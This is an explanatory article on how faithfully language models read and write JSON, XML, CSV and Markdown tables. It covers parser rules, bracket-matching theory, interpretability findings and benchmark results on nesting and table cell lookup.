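# How Faithfully Language Models Parse JSON, XML and Tables

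## What a parser does with JSON, XML and tables

Serialization is the writing of structured data, such as a tree or a grid, as a string from which a program can rebuild it. Shops use it to send orders, sensors to send readings, and software to store settings. A parser applies fixed rules to turn the string back into data, or rejects it. Large language models now read and write the same strings, often without a parser, so there is no guarantee that a model has the data right. The obvious way to check is to compare the model's result with the data a parser would have recovered.

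JSON (JavaScript Object Notation) and XML (Extensible Markup Language) store data as trees. CSV (comma-separated values) and tables in Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text, store it as grids. In *Reading Between the Curly Braces*, He, Cutler and McNutt (2026) date CSV to the 1970s, XML to the mid-1990s and JSON to the early 2000s, and note that most such formats convert into one another without loss. They left CSV out of their experiment on how people read and edit such files because it fits nested data badly.

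### One record in four formats

Take a warehouse record: item 17, a part with the name `Nut & bolt, 3" | zinc`, 40 in stock at Leeds and 12 at York. The name is awkward on purpose. In JSON the record looks like this:

```
{"id": 17, "part": "Nut & bolt, 3\" | zinc", "stock": {"Leeds": 40, "York": 12}}
```

In XML:

```
<item>
  <id>17</id>
  <part>Nut &amp; bolt, 3" | zinc</part>
  <stock><Leeds>40</Leeds><York>12</York></stock>
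</item>
```

In CSV:

```
id,part,stock.Leeds,stock.York
17,"Nut & bolt, 3"" | zinc",40,12
```

And as a Markdown table:

```
| id | part | stock.Leeds | stock.York |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 17 | Nut & bolt, 3" \| zinc | 40 | 12 |
```

Only JSON and XML have containers, which are objects, arrays or elements that hold other values. A JSON object is an unordered set of pairs in curly brackets, each with a name (or key) and a value. A JSON array is an ordered list of values in square brackets. An XML element runs from a start-tag to an end-tag of the same name. *Extensible Markup Language (XML) 1.0 (Fifth Edition)* (Bray, Paoli and colleagues, 2008) requires every element to sit wholly inside its parent, so `<a><b></a></b>` is not XML. CSV and Markdown tables have only rows of cells, so the nested stock figures had to become two columns. The dot in `stock.Leeds` is a private convention between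 sender and receiver, and a CSV parser treats it as an ordinary character in the column name.

A delimiter is a character or tag that marks where a field, record or container begins or ends. Bray (2017), in *The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format*, the internet standard RFC 8259, lists six structural delimiters for JSON, which are the opening and closing square brackets, the opening and closing curly brackets, the colon and the comma. Double quotes mark off strings. In CSV, a comma ends a field and a line break ends a record, but Shafranovich (2005), in *Common Format and MIME Type for Comma-Separated Values (CSV) Files*, lets a field in double quotes contain both, so a record can run over several lines. Pipes separate the cells in a Markdown row, and Pandoc's *8.9 Tables*, a manual page for a document converter, rules out cells that span lines, so each row must fit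 on one line.

The formats treat spaces differently, and the differences are easy to miss. JSON parsers ignore whitespace around the six structural characters. In CSV, a space after a comma belongs to the field. Under GitHub's specification for its dialect of Markdown, parsers trim the spaces around a cell's content. An XML parser must pass every character that is not markup to the application, including the indentation in the example above. Tidying the spaces in a file can therefore change the data in some formats but not in others.

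Escaping means marking a character so that it counts as content and not as a delimiter. The part name needs escaping in all four formats, but the characters differ. JSON needs a backslash before the quote. XML accepts the quote as it is but needs `&amp;` for the ampersand (and `&lt;` for a left angle bracket), unless the writer wraps the text in a CDATA section, which the parser takes literally up to the closing `]]>`. CSV needs quotes around the whole field because it contains a comma and a quote, and the inner quote must be doubled. Markdown needs `\|` for the pipe. A program that puts a JSON string inside a CSV field has to apply the JSON rules first and then the CSV rules.

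The same JSON string can also be written in several ways. Bray gives the example of `"a\\b"` and `"a\u005Cb"`, which decode to the same string. Software that compares them without decoding the escapes may wrongly treat them as different.

### The state a parser keeps

To apply these rules to JSON, a parser tracks two things as it reads. The first is whether the current position is inside a string. Some quotes are part of a string's content, so the parser must distinguish them from delimiters. *Parsing Gigabytes of JSON per Second* (Langdale and Lemire, 2019) describes a fast parser that treats a quote as escaped if it follows an odd number of backslashes and as a delimiter if it follows an even number, including zero, because the backslashes pair off and escape each other. So `"C:\\"` is a complete string that ends in one backslash.

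A character is inside a string exactly when the number of unescaped quotes at or before it is odd. Langdale and Lemire compute this as a running exclusive-or. Let *q*ᵢ be 1 if character *i* is an unescaped quote and 0 otherwise. Then *s*ᵢ = *q*₁ ⊕ *q*₂ ⊕ … ⊕ *q*ᵢ equals 1 from each opening quote through the character before its closing quote.

The other piece of state is a stack of open containers. A stack is a list where items are added (pushed) and removed (popped) only at one end, so the latest item comes off first. For each opening bracket outside a string, the parser pushes "object" or "array". For each closing bracket outside a string, it pops the latest entry, which must match the bracket's type. The nesting depth at any point is the number of entries on the stack.

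A single depth counter is simpler than a stack, but it can't detect crossed brackets. In `{"a":[1}]` the depth goes 1, 2, 1, 0 and ends in balance, even though the brackets cross. More generally, Bruyère, Pérez and Staquet (2022) point out in *Validating Streaming JSON Documents with Learned VPAs* that nested objects and arrays can encode every string of the form *a*ⁿ*b*ᵐ*c*ᵐ*d*ⁿ, in which the *a*s match the *d*s and the *b*s match the *c*s, and that recognizing those strings takes two counters. They also prove that one stack is enough for any JSON schema, a formal description of the fields, types and nesting that a document must have. For each schema, some machine with finitely many states and one stack accepts exactly the documents that the schema allows.

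Here is the procedure on a short document with a trap in it:

```
{"a":{"note":"say \"}\" now"},"b":[1,2]}
```

| Text read | Inside a string afterwards? | Open containers afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `{` | no | object |
| `"a":` | no | object |
| `{` | no | object, object |
| `"note":` | no | object, object |
| `"say` and a space | yes | object, object |
| `\"` | yes | object, object |
| `}` | yes | object, object |
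| `\"` | yes | object, object |
| a space and `now"` | no | object, object |
| `}` | no | object |
| `,"b":` | no | object |
| `[` | no | object, array |
| `1,2` | no | object, array |
| `]` | no | object |
| `}` | no | none |

Five unescaped quotes come before the first closing brace: two around `a`, two around `note`, and one that opens the value. Because five is odd, the brace is part of a string, and the parser leaves its stack unchanged. The parser recovers an object in which `a` maps to an object whose `note` is `say "}" now`, and `b` maps to the array `[1, 2]`.

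If a reader overlooks the backslash just before that brace, the count becomes six and the reader treats the brace as structure. The brace then closes the object at `a` before the note is finished, and the reader misreads everything after it. Counting brackets without regard to strings fails in a similar way, because the text has two opening curly brackets and three closing ones. The quoted brace would close the inner object, the next would close the whole document, and `,"b":[1,2]}` would be left over.

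### How a language model differs

A language model receives text as tokens, which are often several characters long. The tokenizer usually relies on byte-pair encoding, which merges units that often appear side by side, so a closing quote, a brace and a comma may become one token. The model is nearly always a transformer, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, call the standard architecture for building large language models. In each layer, a mechanism called attention gives every token a set of weights over itself and the tokens before it, and mixes in information from them according to those weights. The model uses the result to predict the next token, and then the one after that.

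Unlike a parser, an ordinary transformer has no built-in stack. When it meets a closing brace, it has to work out from the earlier tokens which container the brace closes, if any. A model can learn to do this for many documents, but because the skill is learned, its limits have to be measured. Researchers often study it in isolation on Dyck languages, the sets of correctly nested strings over one or more kinds of bracket. DuSell and Chiang (2023), in *Stack Attention*, observe that standard attention lacks a mechanism for patterns of arbitrary nesting depth, and they built a variant of attention that contains a stack. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *StackTrans*, instead placed stacks between the layers and trained the model to choose when to push, pop or do nothing.

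### Faithful reading, faithful writing and three kinds of error

P(*t*) is the data that a parser recovers from a text *t*. Faithful reading means answering questions about *t* from P(*t*). If two texts parse to the same data, P(*t*) = P(*t*′), a faithful reader gives the same answers for both, so changing only the layout does not change its answers. A test has to check that answers are correct as well as stable, because a model that answered "40" to every question would be stable without being faithful. The test also has to follow each format's rules about what counts as layout, since re-indenting JSON changes only the layout, whereas adding a space inside a CSV row changes the data.

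To write faithfully, the model must do the reverse and turn given data *d* into a text *t* with P(*t*) = *d*. Many texts qualify because spacing, key order and escapes can vary, so a character-by-character comparison with one reference text would reject most of them. Parsing the output before comparing it is more sensible. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) do this in *Right Values, Wrong Places* when they test JSON output. They compare paths, types and values, ignore the order of keys, and repair nothing. A path is the sequence of keys and positions from the root of a document to one value. In the warehouse record, `stock` and then `York` lead to 12.

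Output can go wrong in three ways, all of which can be shown with the warehouse record. If the model drops the last curly bracket, the text is not well-formed, meaning that it breaks the format's grammar, and a strict parser returns no data. If the model writes `{"Leeds": 12, "York": 40}`, the text parses, but each number is a right value at the wrong path. If it writes 21 for York, the path is right but the value is wrong.

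The misplaced value is the easiest error to miss, because a parser accepts it and so does a schema that requires two whole numbers under those keys. Zhang, Wu and their co-authors give the example of a model that lists a Class 1 student under Class 2. The name and grade are preserved, but the next program counts the student in the wrong class. They use two scores to separate the errors. *Value preservation* is the share of expected values that appear anywhere in the output, and *value–path binding accuracy* is the share that also appear at the right path. When the stock figures are swapped, all four values are present but only two are at the right path, so the scores are 100% and 50%. When the output gives 21 for York, both scores are 75%. Text that does not parse gets neither score, and Zhang and colleagues count it as a failure of the whole document. Averages of the two scores therefore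 mean little without the number of outputs that failed to parse.

When reading data, a model makes the second error if it answers a question about York with the figure for Leeds, and the third if it garbles a digit. The counterpart of the first error can occur when a model is given XML with crossed tags. A conforming XML parser must report a fatal error and stop normal processing, but the model may well answer anyway. Its answer may be the one the sender meant, and a person with a damaged file might be grateful for it, but the model has not read the data faithfully, because it repaired the data without saying so.

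### Where parsers disagree

The standards usually allow only one correct result P(*t*) for a text *t*, as assumed above. But they leave some cases open, and in those cases two correct parsers can return different data from the same text.

Repeated keys in JSON are the best-known example. Under RFC 8259, the names in an object "SHOULD" be unique, which means uniqueness is recommended but not required. Bray reports that many programs return only the last pair, others signal an error, and some return every pair. If a model is asked for the stock at York in `{"York": 12, "York": 15}`, an answer of 15 therefore agrees with many parsers and a refusal agrees with others, but an answer of 12 alone matches none of the behaviours Bray lists.

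The lack of a fixed rule for handling duplicate names in JSON is old and deliberate. In the mailing-list thread *JSON Duplicate Keys*, Crockford (2013), who wrote the first RFC on JSON, wished for a strict ban but thought it was no longer possible. He proposed instead that parsers should reject duplicates or, failing that, keep only the last pair. RFC 8259, published in 2017, describes what programs do and imposes neither rule. The parallel standard ECMA-404 does not require unique names at all, as the post *duplicate names in json* points out. In October 2025 a reader reported this mismatch as a mistake in RFC 8259, and the report was rejected a day later, according to the RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* (2025).

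Large numbers are a less well-known problem but probably do more harm in practice, because long identifiers are common. Many parsers store every number in a 64-bit floating-point format, which is exact for whole numbers only up to about 2⁵³. Such a parser turns 9007199254740993 into 9007199254740992. Langdale and Lemire's parser keeps the last digit because it accepts all 64-bit integers. A language model that copies the digits unchanged therefore matches Langdale and Lemire's parser but not the floating-point one. RFC 8259 also lets a parser limit nesting depth, so a very deeply nested document may load in one program and fail in another.

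CSV is looser still. Shafranovich's memo is informational and not a standard, and it describes what most programs seem to do. Each line "should" have the same number of fields, but the memo's own grammar accepts any number, and there is no rule for a short row. Under the four columns of the warehouse file, consider:

```
18,Washer,12
```

A program may reject the row, keep it as a list of three, or pad it on the right, which puts the 12 under Leeds. If the missing field was the Leeds figure, padding puts a right value at the wrong path, even though no language model is involved. Nothing in the text shows whether the first line is a header. Without a separate label on the file, the receiving program decides, and its choice changes the number of records by one. Shafranovich's draft revision of the memo (2024), under the same title, expired in February 2025.

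GitHub's version of Markdown adds empty cells to the end of a table row that is shorter than the header and drops any cells beyond the header's width. If the header and the line of hyphens beneath it have different numbers of cells, it treats them as ordinary text. When a row is longer than the header, the parsers flexmark and pegdown keep the extra cells and let the longest row set the table's width. The correct column count for such a table therefore depends on the parser, so a test that includes one has to name the parser it scores against.

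## Following nested containers

Parsers agree on which container a closing bracket ends, though they may differ over repeated keys and short rows. To measure how well a language model matches brackets without a built-in stack, researchers usually keep only the document's brackets. The resulting strings belong to the Dyck languages, for which there is a good deal of theory and a fair number of experiments. It is less clear how far the results apply to documents that also contain keys and text.

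### Counters and stacks

Dyck-*k* is the set of correctly nested strings over *k* types of bracket. It contains the empty string, any member wrapped in a matching pair of brackets, and any two members written one after the other. Dyck-(*k*, *D*) keeps only the strings whose nesting depth never exceeds *D*. For example, `[{}]` is in Dyck-(2, 2) but is too deep for Dyck-(2, 1), and `[{]}` is in no Dyck language.

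A depth counter is enough to check a string with only one type of bracket. The string is correct if the count never falls below zero and ends at zero. With two or more types, a counter misses crossed brackets, so the parser has to remember the type of every open bracket, in order. With *k* types, there are *k*ᵈ possible sequences of open brackets at depth *d*, so four types at depth 10 give 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576.

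With *k* bracket types and a depth limit of *D*, there are only 1 + *k* + *k*² + … + *k*ᴰ different stacks. For two types and a limit of 4, the total is 31, so a machine with 31 states and one more for rejection could check Dyck-(2, 4) without a stack. With no depth limit, no fixed number of states is enough, and most of the theory depends on this difference.

Apart from brackets inside strings, JSON's objects and arrays behave like Dyck-2, the language of balanced brackets with two bracket types. In XML, each element name acts as its own bracket type, so the number of types, *k*, has no limit.

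### Depth first, then attention

The best-known negative result, from *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (Hahn, 2020), is that a transformer of fixed size cannot handle nesting of unlimited depth on strings of every length. The proof is strictest for "hard" attention, a simplification in which each attention head (one of the parallel attention units in a layer) attends to exactly one position. Actual language models use soft attention, which spreads its weight over many tokens. Changing one of *n* tokens then changes the output by an amount that shrinks roughly as 1/*n*, so on long strings the model cannot remain highly confident in an answer that depends on a single bracket.

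Yao, Peng and colleagues showed in *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* (2021) that limiting nesting depth removes the obstacle. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2024), Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues describe the method as using two attention layers. The first computes the depth at every bracket, and the second uses that depth to attend to the most recent unclosed opening bracket.

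Take the JSON fragment `[{},[{}`, which someone has yet to finish. Without the comma it has six brackets:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bracket | `[` | `{` | `}` | `[` | `{` | `}` |
| Depth after it | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

After bracket 6 the depth is 2, so the model looks back for the latest opening bracket at depth 2. Bracket 5 is nearer but is at depth 3, so the match is bracket 4. Bracket 4 opens an array, so the closing bracket must be `]`. Bracket 2 is also at depth 2, but it comes earlier, and its object closed at bracket 3. This rule works in general because every bracket opened after the latest unclosed one is deeper than it. A model that used the nearest opening bracket instead would write `}` here and make the document invalid.

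The first step is the delicate one, because a head that weights all earlier tokens equally produces an average rather than a count. If each opener scores +1 and each closer −1, the average at bracket 6 is 2/6, and the network must still multiply by the position to get 2. One level of depth changes the average by 1/6 at that point, but by only 1/1000 at the thousandth token. The signal therefore weakens as the string grows, even if the nesting stays shallow, which is much the same dilution that Hahn described.

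### Theories against trained models

A theoretical construction shows that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, October 2026) compares the predictions of seven theories of transformer ability with what models learn in practice. Six of the theories apply to Dyck languages. The tests cover one and two bracket types, with depth limited to 4, limited to 8, or unlimited.

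Their version of the task is demanding. After every bracket the model must list all the symbols that could legally come next, and a string counts as right only if every list in it is right. A model "solves" a length if it gets at least 90% of the strings at that length. In one experiment Altabaa and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer separately at each length, up to 256 bracket pairs. In another they trained on strings of 8 to 32 pairs, tested on up to 256, and tried 27 combinations of model size and positional encoding (the means by which a transformer marks the order of tokens). The main grades are for a limit of 4 and for no limit:

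| Language | Theories that class it as hard | Solved at 256 pairs after training at 256 | Solved at 256 pairs after training up to 32 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dyck-1, depth at most 4 | 0 of 6 | yes | no |
| Dyck-1, no limit | 3 of 6 | no (only up to 64) | yes, in a single run |
| Dyck-2, depth at most 4 | 0 of 6 | yes | no |
| Dyck-2, no limit | 4 of 6 | no (only up to 64) | no |

When nesting depth was limited, the models succeeded, as every theory allows, on test strings no longer than the training strings, but they failed on longer ones. A network that had learned a fully general version of the two-step method should handle strings of any reasonable length, so what these networks learned was tied to the lengths in their training data. Positional encoding may be partly responsible, since Altabaa and colleagues found that it strongly affects whether a model can handle longer inputs.

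The entry for Dyck-1 with no limit is odd. A model trained only on short strings succeeded at 256 pairs, but models trained at 256 pairs failed. This is because the 256-pair experiment used one fixed architecture, while the short-string experiment searched through 27. Only one of the 27 worked, in one of its five training runs, and it had no positional encoding, only a marker at the start of the string. This design suits the counter described above, which depends on the number of brackets and not their positions.

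In the rows without a limit, longer strings also tend to be deeper, so the scores alone cannot separate the effects of length and depth. Altabaa and colleagues drew their strings uniformly from all correct ones, and the average maximum depth of such strings grows roughly as √(π*n*) − 1.5 for *n* pairs, which is about 13 at 64 pairs and 27 at 256.

### Deeper and longer than the training data

Friedman and colleagues trained a very small transformer, with two layers and one attention head in each, on 200,000 strings from Dyck-(20, 10), a language with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten levels deep. They scored only closing brackets at least ten positions away from their openers, and compared only the model's ratings for closing brackets, so it was not penalized for preferring to open another bracket. The model reached perfect accuracy on familiar bracket patterns and near-perfect accuracy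 on new patterns of familiar depth. Memory alone cannot account for this, because there are around ten trillion possible stacks of open brackets. The model's method was close to the one Yao and colleagues described, in which the first layer attends broadly to work out depth and the second attends to the latest unmatched bracket.

On strings nested more deeply than in training, accuracy fell to about 75%. At the shallower levels, when the model attended to the wrong bracket, it tended to pick one exactly two levels too high or too low, because its internal vectors strongly encoded whether a depth was odd or even. When Friedman and colleagues forced the model to put all its attention on the top-scoring bracket, its accuracy at unseen depths rose slightly, so in some of its failures the model had already found the right bracket but mixed in too much information from others.

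If a model tracked the container two levels above the correct one, the error would be hard to notice in JSON. Objects and arrays alternate in many files, as in a list of orders that each have a list of items. Containers two levels apart then have the same type, so the model would still produce the correct closing bracket.

To test the effect of length, Takashiro, Koyama and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration of Fast-Slow Latent Recurrence for Train-Short, Test-Long Generalization*, held the depth limit at 5, used 30 bracket types, and trained on strings of at most 40 brackets. The model had to predict the closing bracket due next at each position. The hardest test strings open one bracket and then repeat a small pair until the string ends, as in `[()()()()`. A long JSON array of flat records has the same shape. Its nesting stays shallow, but each record adds to the distance from the bracket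 that opened the array.

Takashiro and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, an open-weight language model, on their short strings. It stayed accurate well past the training length, but its accuracy fell to about 50% at 20,480 brackets. That is chance level on this test, because every second answer closes the small pair just opened, which a model can do without remembering the outer bracket. Their proposed alternative carries a fixed-size memory along the string and updates it several times per bracket. It kept about 80% accuracy up to a length of 100,000. As they point out, fixed-depth transformers can in principle handle this language at such lengths, so the weakness is in what models learn from short examples.

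### Inside pretrained models

The small models above were trained only on brackets. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (November 2026) examined whether a general language model learns something similar from ordinary text and code. They studied Pythia-1B, an open model with a billion parameters whose training text included source code. It has 144 components: 128 attention heads and 16 feed-forward blocks. The feed-forward blocks process each token's vector separately.

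Ji and colleagues switched off components, observed how the predictions changed, and traced bracket matching to 26 components that work in five stages. Nine components in the first layer encode the current bracket. In the next layers, five feed-forward blocks and three attention heads update a record of which brackets are open. Five heads in later layers retrieve the type of the bracket that needs closing, one feed-forward block converts that type into the matching closing bracket, and three more shape the final prediction.

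Ji and colleagues tested whether the model uses a stack, meaning a record of which containers are open. They identified 24 directions in the model's internal vectors that encode whether each slot of the stack is occupied and by which type of container. Removing these directions from the output of the components that write them reduced accuracy on closing brackets from 61.4% to 14.8%, while removing the same number of random directions left it between 58.4% and 62.6%. This is good evidence that the model uses a stack-like code, which is a stronger finding than detecting one.

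The intact model scored 61.4%, but much of the shortfall arises because the test counts opening brackets as errors even where they are legal. An opening bracket would have been legal at most of the scored positions, and 77% of the model's errors were opening brackets. When Ji and colleagues compared only the four closing brackets with each other, the model ranked the right one first in 86% of cases. However, they traced the circuit on strings containing only brackets separated by spaces, and did not identify it in natural text.

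A much smaller model shows a similar division of labour on a single short example. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) splits the weights of a four-layer model with 67 million parameters into thousands of simple parts. Given the text `< u , v`, the model assigned `>` a probability of 0.547. Removing two of the parts cut this to 0.046, and the probability moved mainly to other closing delimiters such as `)`. Removing the output of the third attention layer (layer 2, counting from zero) similarly lowered the probability of `>` to 0.02 and raised that of `)` from 0.079 to 0.279. In both cases the model still treated something as open but no longer identified which delimiter had opened it. A parser that counts open brackets without keeping a stack of their types typically fails this way when there are several bracket types.

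Bracket depth has proved hard to read from a model's internal vectors. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (Bassi and Tomar, 2026) trained probes, simple classifiers that read a quantity off those vectors, on Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B. The probes identified the indentation level of Python code with about 94% accuracy on new data. For bracket depth, which had eleven possible values, accuracy was 53–57% on new data and at least 99% on the training data. Bassi and Tomar think the probes learned shortcuts from the identity of particular bracket characters. The synthetic strings were also flawed, because every bracket closed with `)` whatever had opened it.

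These probe scores deserve some caution, whether high or low. Bassi and Tomar suggest that the model can tell bracket depth from the token itself, but a `{` looks the same at depth 1 and depth 9, so a probe that had mostly learned tokens would be expected to score low on new data. They did not test whether the models use the depth information when they write. A high score doesn't prove much either, because Ji and colleagues could read depth fairly well from Pythia-1B before it had any training (*R*² = 0.864). The distance back to the latest unmatched opener did emerge during training, with *R*² rising from 0.034 to 0.684.

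Miller, Rai and Yao (2025), in *Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models in Syntactic Code Completion*, gave CodeLlama-7B unfinished lines of Python such as `print(str(str(12` and checked whether it added the right number of closing parentheses. It did so for 88% of 168 prompts. It was right every time when the line needed two or four closing parentheses, but only 76.2% of the time when it needed three. All the failures came from lines with nine to eleven opening parentheses, some of them already closed, while the lines that needed four had no more than eight. The model probably failed to subtract the number of closing parentheses from the number of opening ones correctly once the numbers got large.

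Miller and colleagues also found two attention heads that both track the parentheses already closed. One promotes the right number of missing closers. The other always promotes exactly two, because `))` is a single token in this model's vocabulary, so it helps on lines that need two closers and hurts on the rest. CodeLlama-7B is an old model, and a current one would very likely do better on these lines. But part of its perfect record on two closers came from a head that promotes two on every line, which shows that a high score can come partly from a component that gives the same answer regardless of the input.

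### Bracket tests for language models

Two general benchmarks from 2022, BIG-Bench and HELM, already included a Dyck task. Each gives the model a string with its last closing brackets removed and asks for the missing brackets. This is a fairly easy test because it checks only the stack of open brackets at the end of the string. A model that lost track in the middle and then recovered would still get full marks.

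Altabaa and colleagues gave their stricter task to five pretrained models: GPT-5, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They switched reasoning off and included three worked examples in the prompt. Gemini did not take the Dyck-2 test with a depth limit. On the Dyck tasks in the main grading, none of the models reached 90% at 128 bracket pairs. A four-layer transformer trained for the purpose exceeds 90% at twice that length, provided the depth is limited. Scale and broad training are evidently not enough for this skill, at least when the model has to answer without reasoning first.

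GPT-5 with medium reasoning solved most of the other tasks in the suite at that size, but not Dyck. Altabaa and colleagues suspect the answer format, and the arithmetic supports them, so this result shouldn't be read as a failure to follow nesting. At 128 pairs the answer is a JSON array with 257 entries, one for the start of the string and one after each bracket, and a single wrong entry fails the whole answer. If errors were independent, a model that got 99.9% of entries right would produce a perfect answer only 77% of the time. To pass the 90% mark, it would need to get about 99.96% of entries right. A model could also follow every bracket correctly but lose its place in the long list it is writing.

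The test by Takashiro and colleagues asks for one closing bracket at each position and scores each position separately, which avoids all-or-nothing scoring. Even with hints about the algorithm, frontier models became much less accurate as the strings grew. The models' reasoning used much of their output limit, and Takashiro and colleagues could not test them reliably beyond roughly a thousand brackets. The newest dated model in the Altabaa test is from March 2026, older than the strongest models of December 2026, so the scores are a poor guide to what the best models can do now. They are better evidence about what makes the task hard. As with the small models, accuracy falls as strings get longer, even where the nesting stays shallow.

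### Brackets among keys and text

Real JSON and XML have long stretches of content between the brackets, which makes nested containers harder to follow in one way and easier in another.

It is harder because content dilutes. A head that averages over every token has to pick out a difference of 1/10,000 at the ten-thousandth token, even if only a few hundred of those tokens are brackets. Heads that attend to brackets alone would avoid this, but then the model must know which brackets are structural and which are part of a string. The parser's test, whether the count of unescaped quotes is odd or even, is an awkward thing for a transformer to learn. Altabaa and colleagues included the same odd-or-even problem in their suite, on plain strings of bits, and their small transformers failed on it even at a length of 8, with 65,536 training examples. Accuracy on the training examples themselves was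 between 49.7% and 59.1%, hardly better than a coin toss. (GPT-5 with reasoning did solve it, at up to 128 bits.)

So a language model answering directly probably relies on local signs, such as a colon just before a quote that opens a value, rather than counting quotes. These signs are reliable in most files. They are least reliable where a string contains text that looks like JSON, which is common in logs and in messages that quote other messages.

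The content can make the structure easier to predict. If every record so far has ended after the field `price`, the next one probably will too, so a model can predict the closing brace without a stack. Friedman and colleagues suggest something similar for Java, where the type of a bracket correlates with other features of the surrounding code. Indentation may help even more. Bassi and Tomar's probes decoded it far more accurately than bracket depth, and in a neatly printed JSON file the spaces at the start of a line show the depth directly.

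All these cues can be wrong while the brackets are right, and a parser follows the brackets. A model that does well on tidy, regular files may be using the cues, so its success is weak evidence that it follows nesting. A better check is to remove a file's indentation, or make it misleading, without changing anything inside the strings. The parsed data stay the same, so a model that reads the file faithfully should give the same answers. Records that lack their usual last field, or have an extra level inside them, also test whether a model follows nesting.

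Even perfect bracket matching would not be enough, because nearly all the tests above ask only for the type of the innermost open container. To place a value, a reader needs its whole path. Consider this order:

```
{"order":{"lines":[{"sku":"A1","tax":{"rate":20}}],"rate":5}}
```

The rate of 5 belongs to the order, but only the preceding `}}]` shows this, and a tokenizer may well merge those brackets into one token. A model that misjudges them could attach the 5 to the order line or to its tax and still get full marks on a bracket test, because all three candidates are objects and the next closer is `}` in each case. The stack code in Pythia-1B is encouraging because it covers every slot, not just the top one, but it records bracket types, and there is no evidence that it also holds keys. Benchmarks such as StrucText-Eval and HiBench use fuller structures, so they come closer to testing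 whether a model places values in the right container.

In XML, the same passage would read `</rate></tax></line></lines><rate>5</rate>`. Each closing tag repeats the name of the element it ends, so a reader who has lost track of the nesting can recover it from nearby text. The repeated names make the document longer but should make it easier to read. The bracket experiments cannot confirm this benefit because they did not use tags.

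These results don't suggest that a current model would fail on nesting in a short file with a few levels. They leave more doubt about long arrays, nesting deeper than is usual in training data, and keys that recur at several levels. In those cases, the same error that makes a model put a value in the wrong container when reading can make it close a container too early or too late when writing. Written reasoning is a partial remedy, because the model can note the depth as it goes instead of recovering it from an average. But the notes grow with the number of brackets, and a file with several thousand brackets would need more steps than the models in Takashiro and colleagues' test had room for.

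## Finding rows, columns and cells in tables

Parsing a flat table doesn't require a stack, because its rows never contain other rows. It is difficult because each cell belongs to both a row and a column, and a sequence of text can keep only the rows or only the columns together. CSV, Markdown and HTML all write tables row by row, so the cells of each column are spread through the text.

### From a grid to a line

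Suppose a table has *m* columns, its header is row 0, and its fields are numbered from 1 in the order they appear in the text. The field in row *r* and column *c* then has the number *n* = *mr* + *c*. The cell to its right is field *n* + 1, but the cell below it is field *n* + *m*. In a table with 20 columns and 500 rows, the top and bottom cells of a column are nearly 10,000 fields apart.

In CSV and Markdown tables, column names appear only in the header, so a reader must find a value's column by counting the separators before it in the row and matching that count to the header. HTML wraps each cell in a tag, but an ordinary cell tag doesn't include the column name either. A JSON list of records repeats every key in every record, so the reader can match names instead of counting.

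An empty cell makes the counting harder, as in this stock list:

```
part,Leeds,York,Hull,Bath
bolt,40,12,7,3
nut,25,,9,14
washer,60,31,22,5
```

The York figure for nuts is missing, which leaves two commas side by side. A CSV parser returns five fields for that row, the third of them empty. A reader that takes the two commas for one finds only four:

| Reading of the nut row | Leeds | York | Hull | Bath |
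| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parser | 25 | empty | 9 | 14 |
| Two commas taken as one | 25 | 9 | 14 | nothing |

Every number is still present, but the figure for nuts at Hull now appears under York and the one for Bath appears under Hull, so these values are correct but at the wrong paths.

If a reader skips an empty field but restarts its count at each line break, the error affects only that row. If it instead relies on regular spacing, treating every fifth field as part of the same column, every later field in the file is off by one. The York figure for washers should be field 5 × 3 + 3 = 18, but after the skip, field 18 contains 22, which is the Hull figure.

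### Asking by position and asking by meaning

The York figure for washers can be requested by position or by meaning. Answering "What is in the third row and third column of the data?" is called cell locating, and answering "How many washers are at York?" is called cell lookup. A program that has parsed the table does both with equal ease, but they are rather different tasks for a language model. Locating requires the model to count both rows and columns correctly, and the words in the table don't help. In a lookup, the question shares words with the row and the header, so a model can do most of the task by matching words, but it still has to match the York heading to the right field.

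*NEEDLEINATABLE* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested both skills on the same tables. The researchers collected 750 tables: 250 flat ones from Wikipedia, 250 transposed so that the headers ran down the first column, and 250 with several levels of header and merged cells. They picked 60% of the cells in each table as targets, which gave about 145,000 locating questions and 142,000 lookup questions. GPT-4o wrote the lookup questions, and the researchers kept only those it then answered with the intended cell. This filter probably makes the lookup questions a little easier, especially for GPT-4o.

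These are the average scores on text input, in Markdown and HTML:

| Model | Locating | Lookup |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.2% | 65.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.5% | 47.6% |
| GPT-4o | 26.0% | 68.3% |
| QwQ-32B | 35.4% | 49.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 65.9% | 81.0% |

Llama finds two-thirds of cells when the question describes them, but only about one in sixteen when the question refers to them by number. QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, which write out their reasoning before answering, locate cells better than the other three models, possibly because a model that lists the rows one by one can count them. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 answered only a sample of the questions, to save money.

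On tables with several header levels, DeepSeek-R1 located 72.4% of cells in Markdown but only 9.6% in HTML. It still answered 84.8% of the lookup questions on the HTML versions, so it could evidently find the cells, but not by number. Merged cells are a likely cause. In HTML, a single tag can span three columns, so a model that counts tags gets a different column number from a program that counts positions in the grid.

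Wang, Zheng and colleagues also cropped flat Markdown tables to fixed sizes, from 8 by 8 up to 32 by 32, and asked models for cells at every position, using about 48,000 questions. Accuracy fell as the tables grew. It was highest in the first and last rows and lowest in the middle, for both GPT-4o and the smaller models.

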